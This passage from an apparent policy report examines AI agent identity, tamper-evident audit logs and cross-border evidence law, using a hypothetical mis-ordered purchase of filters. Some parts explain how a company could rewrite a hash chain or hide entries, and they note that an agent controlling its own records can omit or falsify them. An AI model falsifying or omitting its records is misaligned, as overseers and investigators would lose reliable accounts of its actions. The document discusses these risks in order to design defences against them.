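The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Many current practices repeat problems that identity systems have had for decades, according to a NIST post that draws on those responses. In October the agency followed this with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system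 for identifying agents across its own agencies, as reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied where necessary to a supervising agent, a person or a department. These identities would help an investigator at the broker, but the framework does not oblige a supplier in India to recognise them. China's system for registering agents goes further, but it does not oblige companies abroad to recognise its identities either.

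### A precedent from finance

Banks and regulators faced a simpler version of this problem when Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. They struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed, partly because companies had different names in different databases. The G20 governments then backed the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. Approved issuers check each applicant's details against official registers. Anyone can look up a code for free and find the organisation's legal name, its address and any parent company it has reported.

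The LEI spread largely because regulators required it. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have barred investment firms from trading on behalf of a company that needs an LEI but lacks one. No comparable rule exists for agent IDs, and Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that governments could start by having financial institutions ask for IDs when agents make large payments. The payment of 1.8 million euros would probably have counted as large.

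An LEI identifies only the organisation. The broker needs one code for as long as it exists, but it may start thousands of agent instances in a day, too many for a public register to check by hand. It would be more practical to put the company's LEI in every agent's token and let the company number its own instances. The supplier could then look up the hospital's code and learn who claimed to be buying. It would still need proof that the token's signing key belonged to the holder of that code, because anyone can copy a public code.

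McConvey (2026) writes in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that GLEIF, the foundation that manages the LEI system, is one of several organisations building ways to verify agents.

### Linking a person's activities

The privacy risk of detailed logs grows if a person's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a landlord and a recruitment site, because the three can then match their records. Flanagan compares this with the tracking of people across websites, which engineers have spent years trying to limit. Even if the identifier contains no name, the times and details of the agent's activities may reveal whose it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put some people in danger.

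One remedy is to use pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service. An agent might be number 4471 to a pharmacy and 9038 to a landlord, and only the company that issued the numbers would know that they refer to the same agent. An investigator with legal authority could ask that company to link them. Encrypted identifiers, which Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for traces, serve the same purpose. South and colleagues also recommend credentials that let a person disclose only some facts. A supplier could then learn that a hospital had approved a purchase without learning which employee signed for it.

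Even with these methods, two services can match their records if both handled an unusual transaction at the same moment. The company that holds the list of numbers also becomes a target for hackers, and a government could force it to identify the users.

The privacy objection is strong for personal agents but much weaker for a hospital buying filters, because a business normally gives its name when it orders. It therefore seems reasonable to require companies to identify themselves in large purchases while letting individuals use pairwise identifiers.

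### Stolen and missing identities

An agent can present an ID that belongs to someone else. *IDs for AI Systems* distinguishes three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging an ID in another issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections prevent the first, and signatures prevent the second. Preventing the third requires a link between the ID and the particular message or action. A plain OAuth token has no such link, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. Reece proposes that the agent also prove it holds a secret key, which makes a copied token useless without the key.

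If the thief also steals the key, the false records will look exactly like genuine ones. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as sole or conclusive evidence. The hospital's investigator should therefore check whether the order also appears in the broker's own log before concluding that the broker's agent sent it.

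Other agents will have no ID, because people can run agents on their own computers without any company to issue one. A service could refuse these agents or limit what they may do, but this would shut out honest users too. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates in the same way. Dishonest users could get these IDs as easily as honest ones, so an ID would not show who was behind an agent unless somebody also checked the user's identity.

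### Sub-agents and shell companies

Suppose the broker's agent creates a sub-agent that exists for four seconds to convert quantities into the supplier's units. On day 40, the sub-agent's identifier is useless unless the broker has kept a record of what the sub-agent did and which agent created it. The usual solution is to link each sub-agent to its parent, but someone must first notice that the sub-agent exists. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) reported that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A user can also break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one.

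The broker can avoid part of this problem because the program that runs its agents also starts their sub-agents. That program could number each sub-agent and record its parent before letting it act. Outsiders would need only the broker's name and one reference number, and the broker would keep the details. This method does not work when an agent hires help from another company's service under a separate account, as in the scam-call example.

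A chain of identifiers may also lead to a shell company with no staff and no money. If the supplier had been set up to collect one large payment, it could have emptied its account and closed within the 40 days. The hospital would then know the company's correct name but have nobody to sue. The LEI's information on parent companies helps only in part, because it covers only parents that include the company in their accounts. When the owner is a private person, the search may end with the shell company.

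A register is also only as reliable as the checks on its entries. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's identity could also help find others who have accepted some responsibility for the agent, such as an insurer. An insurer that can pay would be more useful to the hospital than the exact name of a company with no assets. The payment service may also know who opened the supplier's account, because financial firms have to verify their customers.

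### How many agents identify themselves

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) reports that some cloud-based agents now sign their requests. Others work inside a person's own browser or phone app, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Because a service cannot count the agents it mistakes for people, it cannot tell from its own records what share of agents identify themselves.

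Loosemore therefore advises services to check an agent's credentials when it has them, and to limit the action itself, whoever seems to be behind it. The limits include a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation before anything unusual, and a receipt. In the filter case, a receipt sent to the hospital on the day of the order would have shown the 1.8 million euro price about 40 days before anyone noticed it, even if every agent had been anonymous.

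Investigators must allow for the same uncertainty when they read a log. An order in the supplier's records from a person's account, with no agent credentials, would not be evidence that a person placed it.

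## Showing that records are complete and unaltered

Each company in the filter case keeps its own records, and some could lose a lot of money over what those records contain. The broker has 40 days to change its log before the hospital notices anything. If it altered the hospital's request from 1,200 filters to 1,200 boxes, the mistake would look like the hospital's.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the record before it. If the broker kept its agent's records this way, they might look like this, with each hash shortened to four digits.

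| Record | Contents | Hash of the previous record | This record's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note: the supplier counts in boxes | None | 7d3a |
| 2 | The hospital requests 1,200 filters | 7d3a | c41e |
| 3 | The agent orders 1,200 boxes | c41e | 09b7 |
| 4 | The agent instructs a payment of 1.8 million euros | 09b7 | e652 |

If the broker changes record 2 to "1,200 boxes", that record's hash changes too, perhaps to 5f20. Record 3 still contains c41e, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find a mismatch.

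The broker can hide this by putting 5f20 in record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, so the broker must also update record 4, and so on to the end of the chain. A computer can do this for a million records in seconds, and the rebuilt chain passes every check. Signing each record doesn't prevent this, because the broker holds the key and can sign the new versions.

Changes the broker makes to the chain can be detected if someone else has kept the original last hash. If the hospital had received e652 on the day of the order, the broker could not have produced an altered chain ending in the same hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents in which the last record of each session contains a hash covering the session. Operators should store this hash in a separate append-only system, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. The broker can still rewrite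 the session undetected until someone else has the hash.

A chain also doesn't reveal a deletion from its end, only one between two records, as Toraman (2026) points out in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*. If the broker removed record 4, the other three would still fit together. Sharif's closing record helps, because its absence is suspicious, but a crash can also leave a session without one.

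Privacy law sometimes requires a company to delete a record from the middle of a chain. In Sharif's format, the company replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash and gives a reason for the deletion. The broker could therefore erase the hospital's request, but could not replace it with a different one. An investigator should be sceptical if the stated reason is privacy, since a request for filters contains almost no personal data.

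### Merkle trees

To check record 2 against the last hash in a chain, the hospital needs every later record. These may include other customers' orders, which the broker has good reason to keep private. A Merkle tree removes the need for those records by combining the hashes in pairs.

With the same four records, the broker would:

1. Hash each record separately, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Join h1 to h2 and hash the result, giving h12, and do the same with h3 and h4, giving h34.
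3. Join h12 to h34 and hash the result, giving the root.

The broker publishes only the root. To prove later that record 2 is in the tree, it gives the hospital the record, h1 and h34. The hospital hashes the record to get h2, combines h1 with h2 to get h12, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this matches the published root, record 2 is unaltered. The hospital sees only hashes of the other three records, not their contents.

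Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

A similar proof shows that records have only been added to a log. When the broker's log held two records, its root was h12. Anyone who kept that root can combine it with h34 and compare the result with the new root. A match proves that the first two records have not changed. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, Steele, Birkholz and colleagues give standard formats for both proofs. They recommend leaving the root out of the message that carries a proof, so that the recipient's software must compute it from the record. Otherwise, faulty software might accept a valid signature on a root without checking that the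 record belongs to that root.

### Transparency logs

The broker could still show one root to the hospital and another to a regulator. A transparency log reduces this risk because a separate service keeps the tree. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea to other kinds of statement. The IETF published their design, known as SCITT, as a standard in June. It was written for software supply chains, for example to record who tested a program, but it can carry statements about other things. In the filter case, it could work like this:

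1. The supplier's software signs the message about boxes.
2. It sends the signed message to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting entries.
3. The service adds the message to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the message is in the tree.
4. The supplier sends the message and the receipt to the broker, whose software can check both without contacting the service.

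The supplier would then find it hard to deny sending the message. With a signature alone, it could claim that someone stole its key later and forged a backdated message. The receipt rules this out if the service records when the message was registered, although the supplier could still claim that the thief already had the key by then.

Companies may register entries some time after signing them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may appear in a different sequence from the one in which companies signed them, unless the service's rules guarantee otherwise. If a broker signed its order at 10:00 and registered it at noon, the receipt would prove only that the order existed by noon.

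The service might also dishonestly keep two versions of the log. Toraman notes that a receipt protects its holder against this only if somebody monitors the log and checks that existing entries are never changed or removed. SCITT lets companies register the same statement with several services, so those in different countries need not agree on one to trust. The hospital could insist on a service in Germany and the supplier on one in India.

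### Attestation

Attestation addresses the risk that the program writing the records is itself faulty or designed to falsify them. Typically, a chip hashes each piece of software as the computer starts, stores the hashes where that software can't change them, and signs them on request. An outsider then compares the signed hashes with those of an inspected version.

In the filter case, attestation could show which version of the purchasing program the broker was running on the day of the order. An investigator could then examine that version to see whether it dropped the supplier's name from stored notes. The broker's attestation would not show which language model had answered the program's requests, because the model ran on another company's computers. That company would need to provide its own attestation.

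"Attestation" also has a looser meaning. US government guidance quoted by Birkholz and colleagues uses it for a statement that something meets specified requirements. A broker that describes its system as "attested" may therefore hold signed hashes from a chip or only a signed form. Kühlewind and Birkholz make attestation optional in their auditing architecture.

### Two formats for agents' records

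Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is one of several drafts that apply these techniques to agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to what a record should contain. Both are individual proposals to the IETF, not standards.

| | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One record per event, in a chain | One file per conversation |
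| Contents | Hashes of inputs, outputs and reasoning | Full messages, tool inputs and outputs, and reasoning where available |
| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures | A signature on the whole file |
| Outside evidence | A session hash stored elsewhere; optional timestamps from an outside authority | Registration with a SCITT service |
| Suggested retention | 12 months for high-risk systems, 6 for others | 12 months |

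The conversation format would be more useful to the hospital's investigator, because the file would contain the words "1,200 boxes" and perhaps the model's reasons for the order. In Sharif's format, the order would appear only as a hash of the details sent to the ordering tool. A company that wanted to keep the text would have to store it in a separate system, where it could delete the text without breaking the chain. In the conversation format, however, software signs the file only at the end of the conversation or at set checkpoints, so nobody can detect a change made before then.

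Neither format has a record type for an agent's memory, and neither does the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz. The conversation format originated in coding assistants, so it has fields for the files an agent changed and the version of the code it was working on, but no entry type for one agent delegating to another, which Sharif's format has.

The first version of Sharif's draft, from March, let companies write every record after the event. A record written afterwards can't prove that anyone checked a payment before making it. The August version therefore requires high-risk systems to write a record, including the decision to allow the payment, before making any payment. A purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the broker could ignore this rule and still comply with the format. The broker could also write the record after the payment and label it as written before,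 and the chain alone would not reveal this. An outside timestamp would reveal it if the timestamp were later than the payment service's record of the payment.

Sharif also recommends that agents with verified identities leave the recording to a separate component, such as a gateway that all their messages pass through. According to the draft, this component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but its owner may have one. If the broker runs both the agent and the gateway, it has the same reason to change either log. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, which stops an agent from forging them but still relies on the platform being honest. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, wants an independent party to hold the evidence, so that investigators don't need the operator's cooperation.

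### False entries and missing entries

These techniques preserve a false entry as faithfully as a true one. If the supplier counted in single filters, its signed and registered message about boxes would still be wrong. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only who issued a statement. Toraman lists other things a receipt does not establish, including that the agent acted correctly, that its inputs were complete, that a particular person approved the action beforehand, and that the action had its intended effect. For example, a receipt for the payment instruction would not show that the money had arrived.

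The techniques also cannot show that a company recorded everything. Under SCITT, issuers can register some statements and leave out others. The February version of *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* warns that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. If a broker never recorded the note, its chain would still be valid.

Another company's records can expose many omissions. This works best if the recipient of each message returns a signed acknowledgement containing the message's hash. The sender then holds evidence of receipt, which the recipient can't delete.

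| What the broker hides | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's message about boxes | The supplier's copy, with the broker's signed acknowledgement |
| The hospital's request for single filters | The hospital's copy, with the broker's signed acknowledgement |
| The order for 1,200 boxes | The supplier's copy, with the broker's signature |
| Its agent's reading of the note | Nothing outside the broker |

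If the companies also number their messages, an investigator can find a gap without knowing what is missing. For example, if the broker produces messages 1 to 6 and 8 to 20 from the supplier, the investigator can ask both companies for message 7. But events inside one company have no matching record at another, and in the filter case these include the step where the agent went wrong. For those events, an investigator has to rely on the broker's recording software and any attestation of it.

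The comparison does not work for anything that passed only between companies that collude. If the broker and the supplier both deleted the message about boxes and renumbered the rest, the hospital could not expose the deletion, because it never saw the message. The hospital would still have its own request and the broker's acknowledgement, and the payment service would still have its record of the payment.

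A transparency log makes collusion harder because the companies have to plan it in advance. If they had registered the message when the supplier sent it, the entry would remain after both deleted their copies, and they would have to explain why neither could produce the text. They could avoid this only by agreeing not to register the message, nine days before the order and 49 days before anyone complained. Such an agreement is plausible for a planned fraud, but much less so for a mistake that both companies later want to hide.

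Customers can press companies to register their records. Birkholz and colleagues advise recipients to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust. If the payment service refused to pay for any order without a receipt, the broker would have to register its orders. The broker could still leave out any record that no outsider asked to see, such as its agent's notes.

### Keeping business secrets out of a shared log

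Suppliers don't want competitors to read their orders in a public log, so SCITT allows a company to register only a hash and keep the text private. Outsiders then see only that the company registered something at a certain time.

A hash does not hide a short, predictable text well. A competitor who knew the format of the supplier's orders could try every quantity up to 10,000 with each of 1,000 likely prices. An ordinary computer can hash those ten million combinations in under a minute, and a match would reveal the order. The usual defence is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and to keep the number with the original. If the company loses the number, though, it can no longer prove that the text matches the hash.

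The log's size and timing can also reveal information. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of security breaches. A receipt discloses the log's length, so anyone who receives one learns how many breaches came before. A log used only by the broker would reveal roughly how many orders the broker handles. If many companies shared the log, its length would reveal little about any one of them.

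### Machine records in US courts

A record that passes every cryptographic check still has to be admitted as evidence. Suppose the hospital sues the US model company in federal court and wants to use the broker's log. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hospital must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the hospital claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can do this by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system gives accurate results.

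This would once have required a witness from the broker. Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have allowed a written certificate instead:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A qualified person certifies that a digital check, usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original.

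The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. In a civil case, a person abroad may sign it if signing a false one would be a crime there, so an engineer in Singapore could certify the broker's log. The certificate settles only authenticity, so the model company could still argue that the log was irrelevant or that parts of it were inadmissible hearsay.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) would fit a hash chain well, but it would prove only that the hospital's copy matched the broker's file. Rule 902(13) is harder to apply to agents, because it is not obvious whether the logging program or the language model must be accurate. For a log of what the agent did, certifying the logging program should be enough. An engineer could honestly certify that this program copies every order correctly, but no one could certify that the model always orders the right quantity,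 and the hospital's case depends on the model having ordered the wrong one.

Critics argue that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports that a memo to the federal rules committee warned against simply abolishing the rule, because courts also rely on it for simple machine evidence.

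The committee has separately proposed a Rule 707 for machine output that resembles an expert's opinion. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule would probably not affect the broker's log, but it could well apply to a report in which an AI system read all the logs and concluded that the broker's agent caused the loss.

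The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while the American Association for Justice finds it too broad. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises changes to the rules, sent the proposal back for revision and further study in June 2026. The advisory committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards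 shelving the project.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly, so a party that relies on a computer record doesn't have to prove that the system was reliable unless the other party first produces some evidence of a fault.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Criminal courts then applied to computers the older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

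At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches began to see shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people for offences such as theft and false accounting, and other prosecutors brought further cases.

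The presumption meant that defendants needed evidence of a fault in Horizon to challenge the figures, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have provided it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of more than £74,000. Her lawyers asked for more of the system's records and argued that she could not have a fair trial without them. The trial went ahead, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

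In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The judge described the original version as "not remotely robust". The court also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

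If Fujitsu had used a hash chain with outside receipts, the chain might have exposed the remote changes, but it would not have exposed the errors, because Horizon recorded those false figures from the start. Subpostmasters needed independent records to compare with Horizon's, such as a bank's record of the same transaction. They also needed access to what Fujitsu already knew about the system's faults.

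Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated records. One difficulty was deciding which records a strict rule should cover, since applying it to every computer record would include the text messages and photographs that courts see every day.

That distinction is harder to make with an agent's log. If the filter dispute reached an English court, the presumption would support the broker's record that its agent ordered 1,200 boxes, and that record would be correct. But the presumption would not help the court decide whether the agent was "working properly" when it chose that number, because no component had broken down. To argue that point, the hospital would need the stored note, the agent's full input and the software version, and most of that evidence is in Singapore.

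## Obtaining records abroad in a criminal investigation

Prosecutors can usually demand records only from companies in their own country. To get records from a company in another country, they have traditionally had to ask that country's government for help, although some newer laws and treaties let them send an order directly to the company. Electronic evidence is relevant to an estimated 85% of criminal investigations in the EU, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports in *E-Evidence* that at least 55% of investigations involve a request for such evidence from another country.

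Suppose German prosecutors suspect that someone at the supplier planted the note about boxes to inflate the order. An honest supplier could have sent the same message, so the prosecutors need evidence of what the supplier intended. Suppose also that the supplier's sales agent uses the same US company's model as the hospital's agent. The prosecutors would want:

- the sales agent's instructions, and any similar messages to other brokers, from the supplier in India
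- the original message and the stored note, from the broker in Singapore
- the name of whoever opened the supplier's account, and the destination of the 1.8 million euros, from the payment service in the UK
- another copy of the sales agent's instructions, from the model company in the US

The US copy could be the most valuable of these, because the supplier could rewrite its own copy of the instructions but not the copies its agent had already sent to the model company.

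### Asking another government for help

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process in which one state gathers evidence for another state's criminal case. A German request to the United States works roughly like this:

1. The German prosecutor writes a request that sets out the facts, the suspected offence and the records wanted, and has it translated.
2. German justice officials check the request and send it to the US Department of Justice.
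3. The department checks the request against the treaty and US law. If something is missing, it sends questions back to Germany.
4. A US prosecutor applies to a court for an order. For the contents of communications, this is normally a warrant, which requires "probable cause" to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime.
5. The company gives the records to the US authorities, who review them and send them to Germany.

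Singapore, India and the UK have similar procedures. A state may refuse to help if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law.

The process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. The European Commission also used a figure of ten months when it proposed a faster system in 2018, and compared it with 120 days for a European Investigation Order, which most EU countries use to request evidence from one another. Investigators may also not know where to send a request, because the evidence can be in an unknown location or on servers in several countries, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

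In the filter case, a US court might well refuse the warrant at first, because the prosecutors have only a message that may be true and an order that another company's agent got wrong. Their case would be stronger if other brokers had received the same message and also ordered too much, or if the supplier had emptied its account on the day the money arrived. The UK payment records could show what happened to the money, so it makes sense to request them early.

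Records may disappear during those months. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, lets one member ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a full request. Once the full request arrives, the data stays preserved until the other state decides on it. Germany, the US and the UK belong to the convention, but India and Singapore do not.

### Orders that go directly to a company

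Within the EU, a judge or prosecutor can now bypass most of this process. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A companion directive requires companies that offer certain online services in the EU to name one of their offices or a legal representative there to receive orders from authorities in other member states. A company cannot refuse an order just because its servers are outside the EU.

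A European Production Order requires the company to hand over data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) describes emergencies as including cases where delay could significantly harm an investigation. The Regulation's definition is narrower and requires an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. An overpayment for filters would not qualify, even if the company were about to delete the evidence.

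A European Preservation Order requires the company to keep data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. Within that time, the authority only has to issue a request for the data, through either a production order or mutual legal assistance. The company must then keep the data until it has answered the request. If a company received a preservation order on day 45 of the filter case, the prosecutors would have until day 105 to issue the request, or day 135 with the extension.

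The Regulation sets stricter conditions for more sensitive data.

| Data | Example | Who may order its production | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | The name and billing details on an account | A judge or prosecutor | Any |
| Data requested only to identify a user | The internet address from which someone logged in | A judge or prosecutor | Any |
| Traffic data | The time, sender and recipient of a message | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences |
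| Content | The message about boxes, a stored note or an agent's instructions | A judge | The same as for traffic data |

Police and other investigators can also start an order, but someone listed in the third column must approve it. A prosecutor may order any of these data to be preserved, for any offence. Fraud carries a maximum sentence of five years in Germany, so the prosecutors in the filter case could ask a judge to order the production of content.

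For traffic data and content, the judge must normally notify the authorities in the addressee's country, who have 10 days to object. The judge can skip this step if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the offence took place in the judge's own country and that the person whose data are sought lives there. If a company ignores an order, the authorities in the addressee's country can enforce it. National law must allow fines of up to 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

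An order covers only data that the company already holds when it receives the order. The Regulation does not set how long companies must keep records, and authorities cannot use it to monitor what an agent does next.

### Whether the Regulation covers AI companies

The Regulation's definition of a service provider covers communications services, services that manage internet names and addresses, and other online services that let users communicate with one another or that store or process data for them. A service that stores or processes data qualifies on that basis only if data storage is "a defining component" of the service. The definition excludes financial services and does not mention AI.

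Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) says the rules cover AI chatbots, but warns that it is unclear when storage is a defining part of a service. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence package* says the rules exclude online software for which storage is not essential, and shops whose customers can only contact the merchant. These tests would probably give the following results in an agent network.

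| Service | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that saves conversations | Yes | Users expect to return to their conversations |
| Model that other companies' software calls | Uncertain | The main service is generating text, and the provider may store little or nothing |
| Platform that keeps agents' memories, files and logs | Yes | The agents could not do their work without the stored data |
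| Document storage tool | Yes | Storage is the whole service |
| Unit conversion tool | No | It has no need to keep the numbers |
| Payment service | No | It is a financial service |
| Broker | Depends | A marketplace where buyers and sellers can write to one another is covered; a broker that only takes orders is not |
| Supplier selling its own goods | No | Its customers contact only the supplier |

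Even if the Regulation covers the model company, it would not help prosecutors get the supplier's instructions. Orders can cover only data about services offered in the EU, and the supplier uses the model in India, so prosecutors could get the prompts that the hospital's agent sent but not those from the supplier's agent. The hospital can hand over its own prompts without an order if it kept them.

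An order should normally go to the company that decides how and why to use the data. When a business rents an agent platform, that company is usually the business. Prosecutors may go directly to the platform if they cannot identify the business or if contacting it could harm the investigation, for example because it is a suspect. They can also ask the platform not to tell its customer. A platform in the EU could be a useful source when the suspect's agent runs on it.

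*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that the law treats a private user's conversation with a chatbot as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a conversation with a lawyer.

### Missing laws and the first months

Many countries were not ready when the Regulation took effect. Member states had until 18 February 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive on addressees. In March the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported full implementation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). A week before the Regulation took effect, Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* counted 11 states with implementing laws, 6 with drafts and 10 that had published nothing. The 11 include Denmark, which is bound by the directive but not by the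 Regulation, so only 10 of the 26 states taking part in the new system had passed their laws.

*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that if a country lacks the national law, a company may be unable to name an addressee there, and prosecutors then do not know where to send the order. In informal guidance from late July, the Commission advised authorities not to send orders to addressees in countries that had not yet chosen an enforcing authority. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* warns that some authorities may try anyway.

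Germany and Ireland both had their laws in place, which matters for a German request to a US technology company because many of these companies have their European offices in Ireland. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) expected the country to play a central role for this reason. Heuking (2026) reports that the German connection to the EU's system for sending orders was running on 18 August, with 952 courts and central offices attached.

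French magistrates still could not use the new orders in late September because France had no implementing law, and several complained to the government, according to Loupia's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) notes that authorities elsewhere had begun to send orders by 25 September.

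The IT system for sending orders was also incomplete. Every member state has chosen the Commission's software, JUDEX, but national authorities still have to install it and connect to it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* lists the companies' own secure platforms among the temporary alternatives. The deadlines are the same whichever route an order takes.

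These reports do not show how many orders companies have answered on time. Member states must send the Commission their 2026 figures by 31 March 2027, but the Commission's first annual report may not appear until June 2028. Some delays were predictable, since Eurojust named notifications, legal privileges and differences between national systems as likely difficulties in February, according to *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications* (Paquiry, 2026).

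### The US CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to obey US orders for data they control, even if the data are stored abroad. Microsoft had disputed this in a case about emails stored in Ireland, and the Act settled the question before the Supreme Court could rule.

The Act also lets the US government make agreements with other countries. Without one, US law generally forbids these companies to give the contents of communications directly to a foreign government. Under an agreement, each country's authorities can send orders directly to companies in the other when investigating serious crimes. The agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. The United States has also negotiated with Canada and the EU. The EU talks were still under way in June 2026, according to Salgado and colleagues,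 so the German prosecutors would have to rely on mutual legal assistance.

British prosecutors would have an easier time. The payment went through a British company, so they might open their own investigation. The US–UK agreement covers companies that let the public process *or* store data, so it fits a model company better than the EU definition does. The supplier is in India, so the ban on British orders that target Americans or people in the United States would not apply. The prosecutors could therefore ask the model company directly for the sales agent's instructions.

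British authorities could not issue an order on Germany's behalf, because the CLOUD Act forbids partner countries to do so for another government. Britain would need its own reason to investigate, such as suspected money laundering through the supplier's account.

### Two conventions

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let authorities ask companies in other member countries directly for subscriber data. It would also speed up requests between governments for subscriber and traffic data, and for content in emergencies. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect, but by mid-2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Even once in force, it would not cover the Singaporean or Indian records unless those countries first joined the Budapest Convention.

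The UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach further, because any state can join. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but signing alone does not oblige a state to hand over evidence. The convention remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Despite its name, the UN convention also covers electronic evidence of other serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The suspected fraud would qualify in Germany. Human rights groups object that each state decides which acts carry such a sentence, so a government could use the convention to collect evidence against its critics. The state that receives a request may refuse it if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions,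 religion or ethnic origin, but this protects people only if that state is willing to refuse.

### Laws that forbid disclosure

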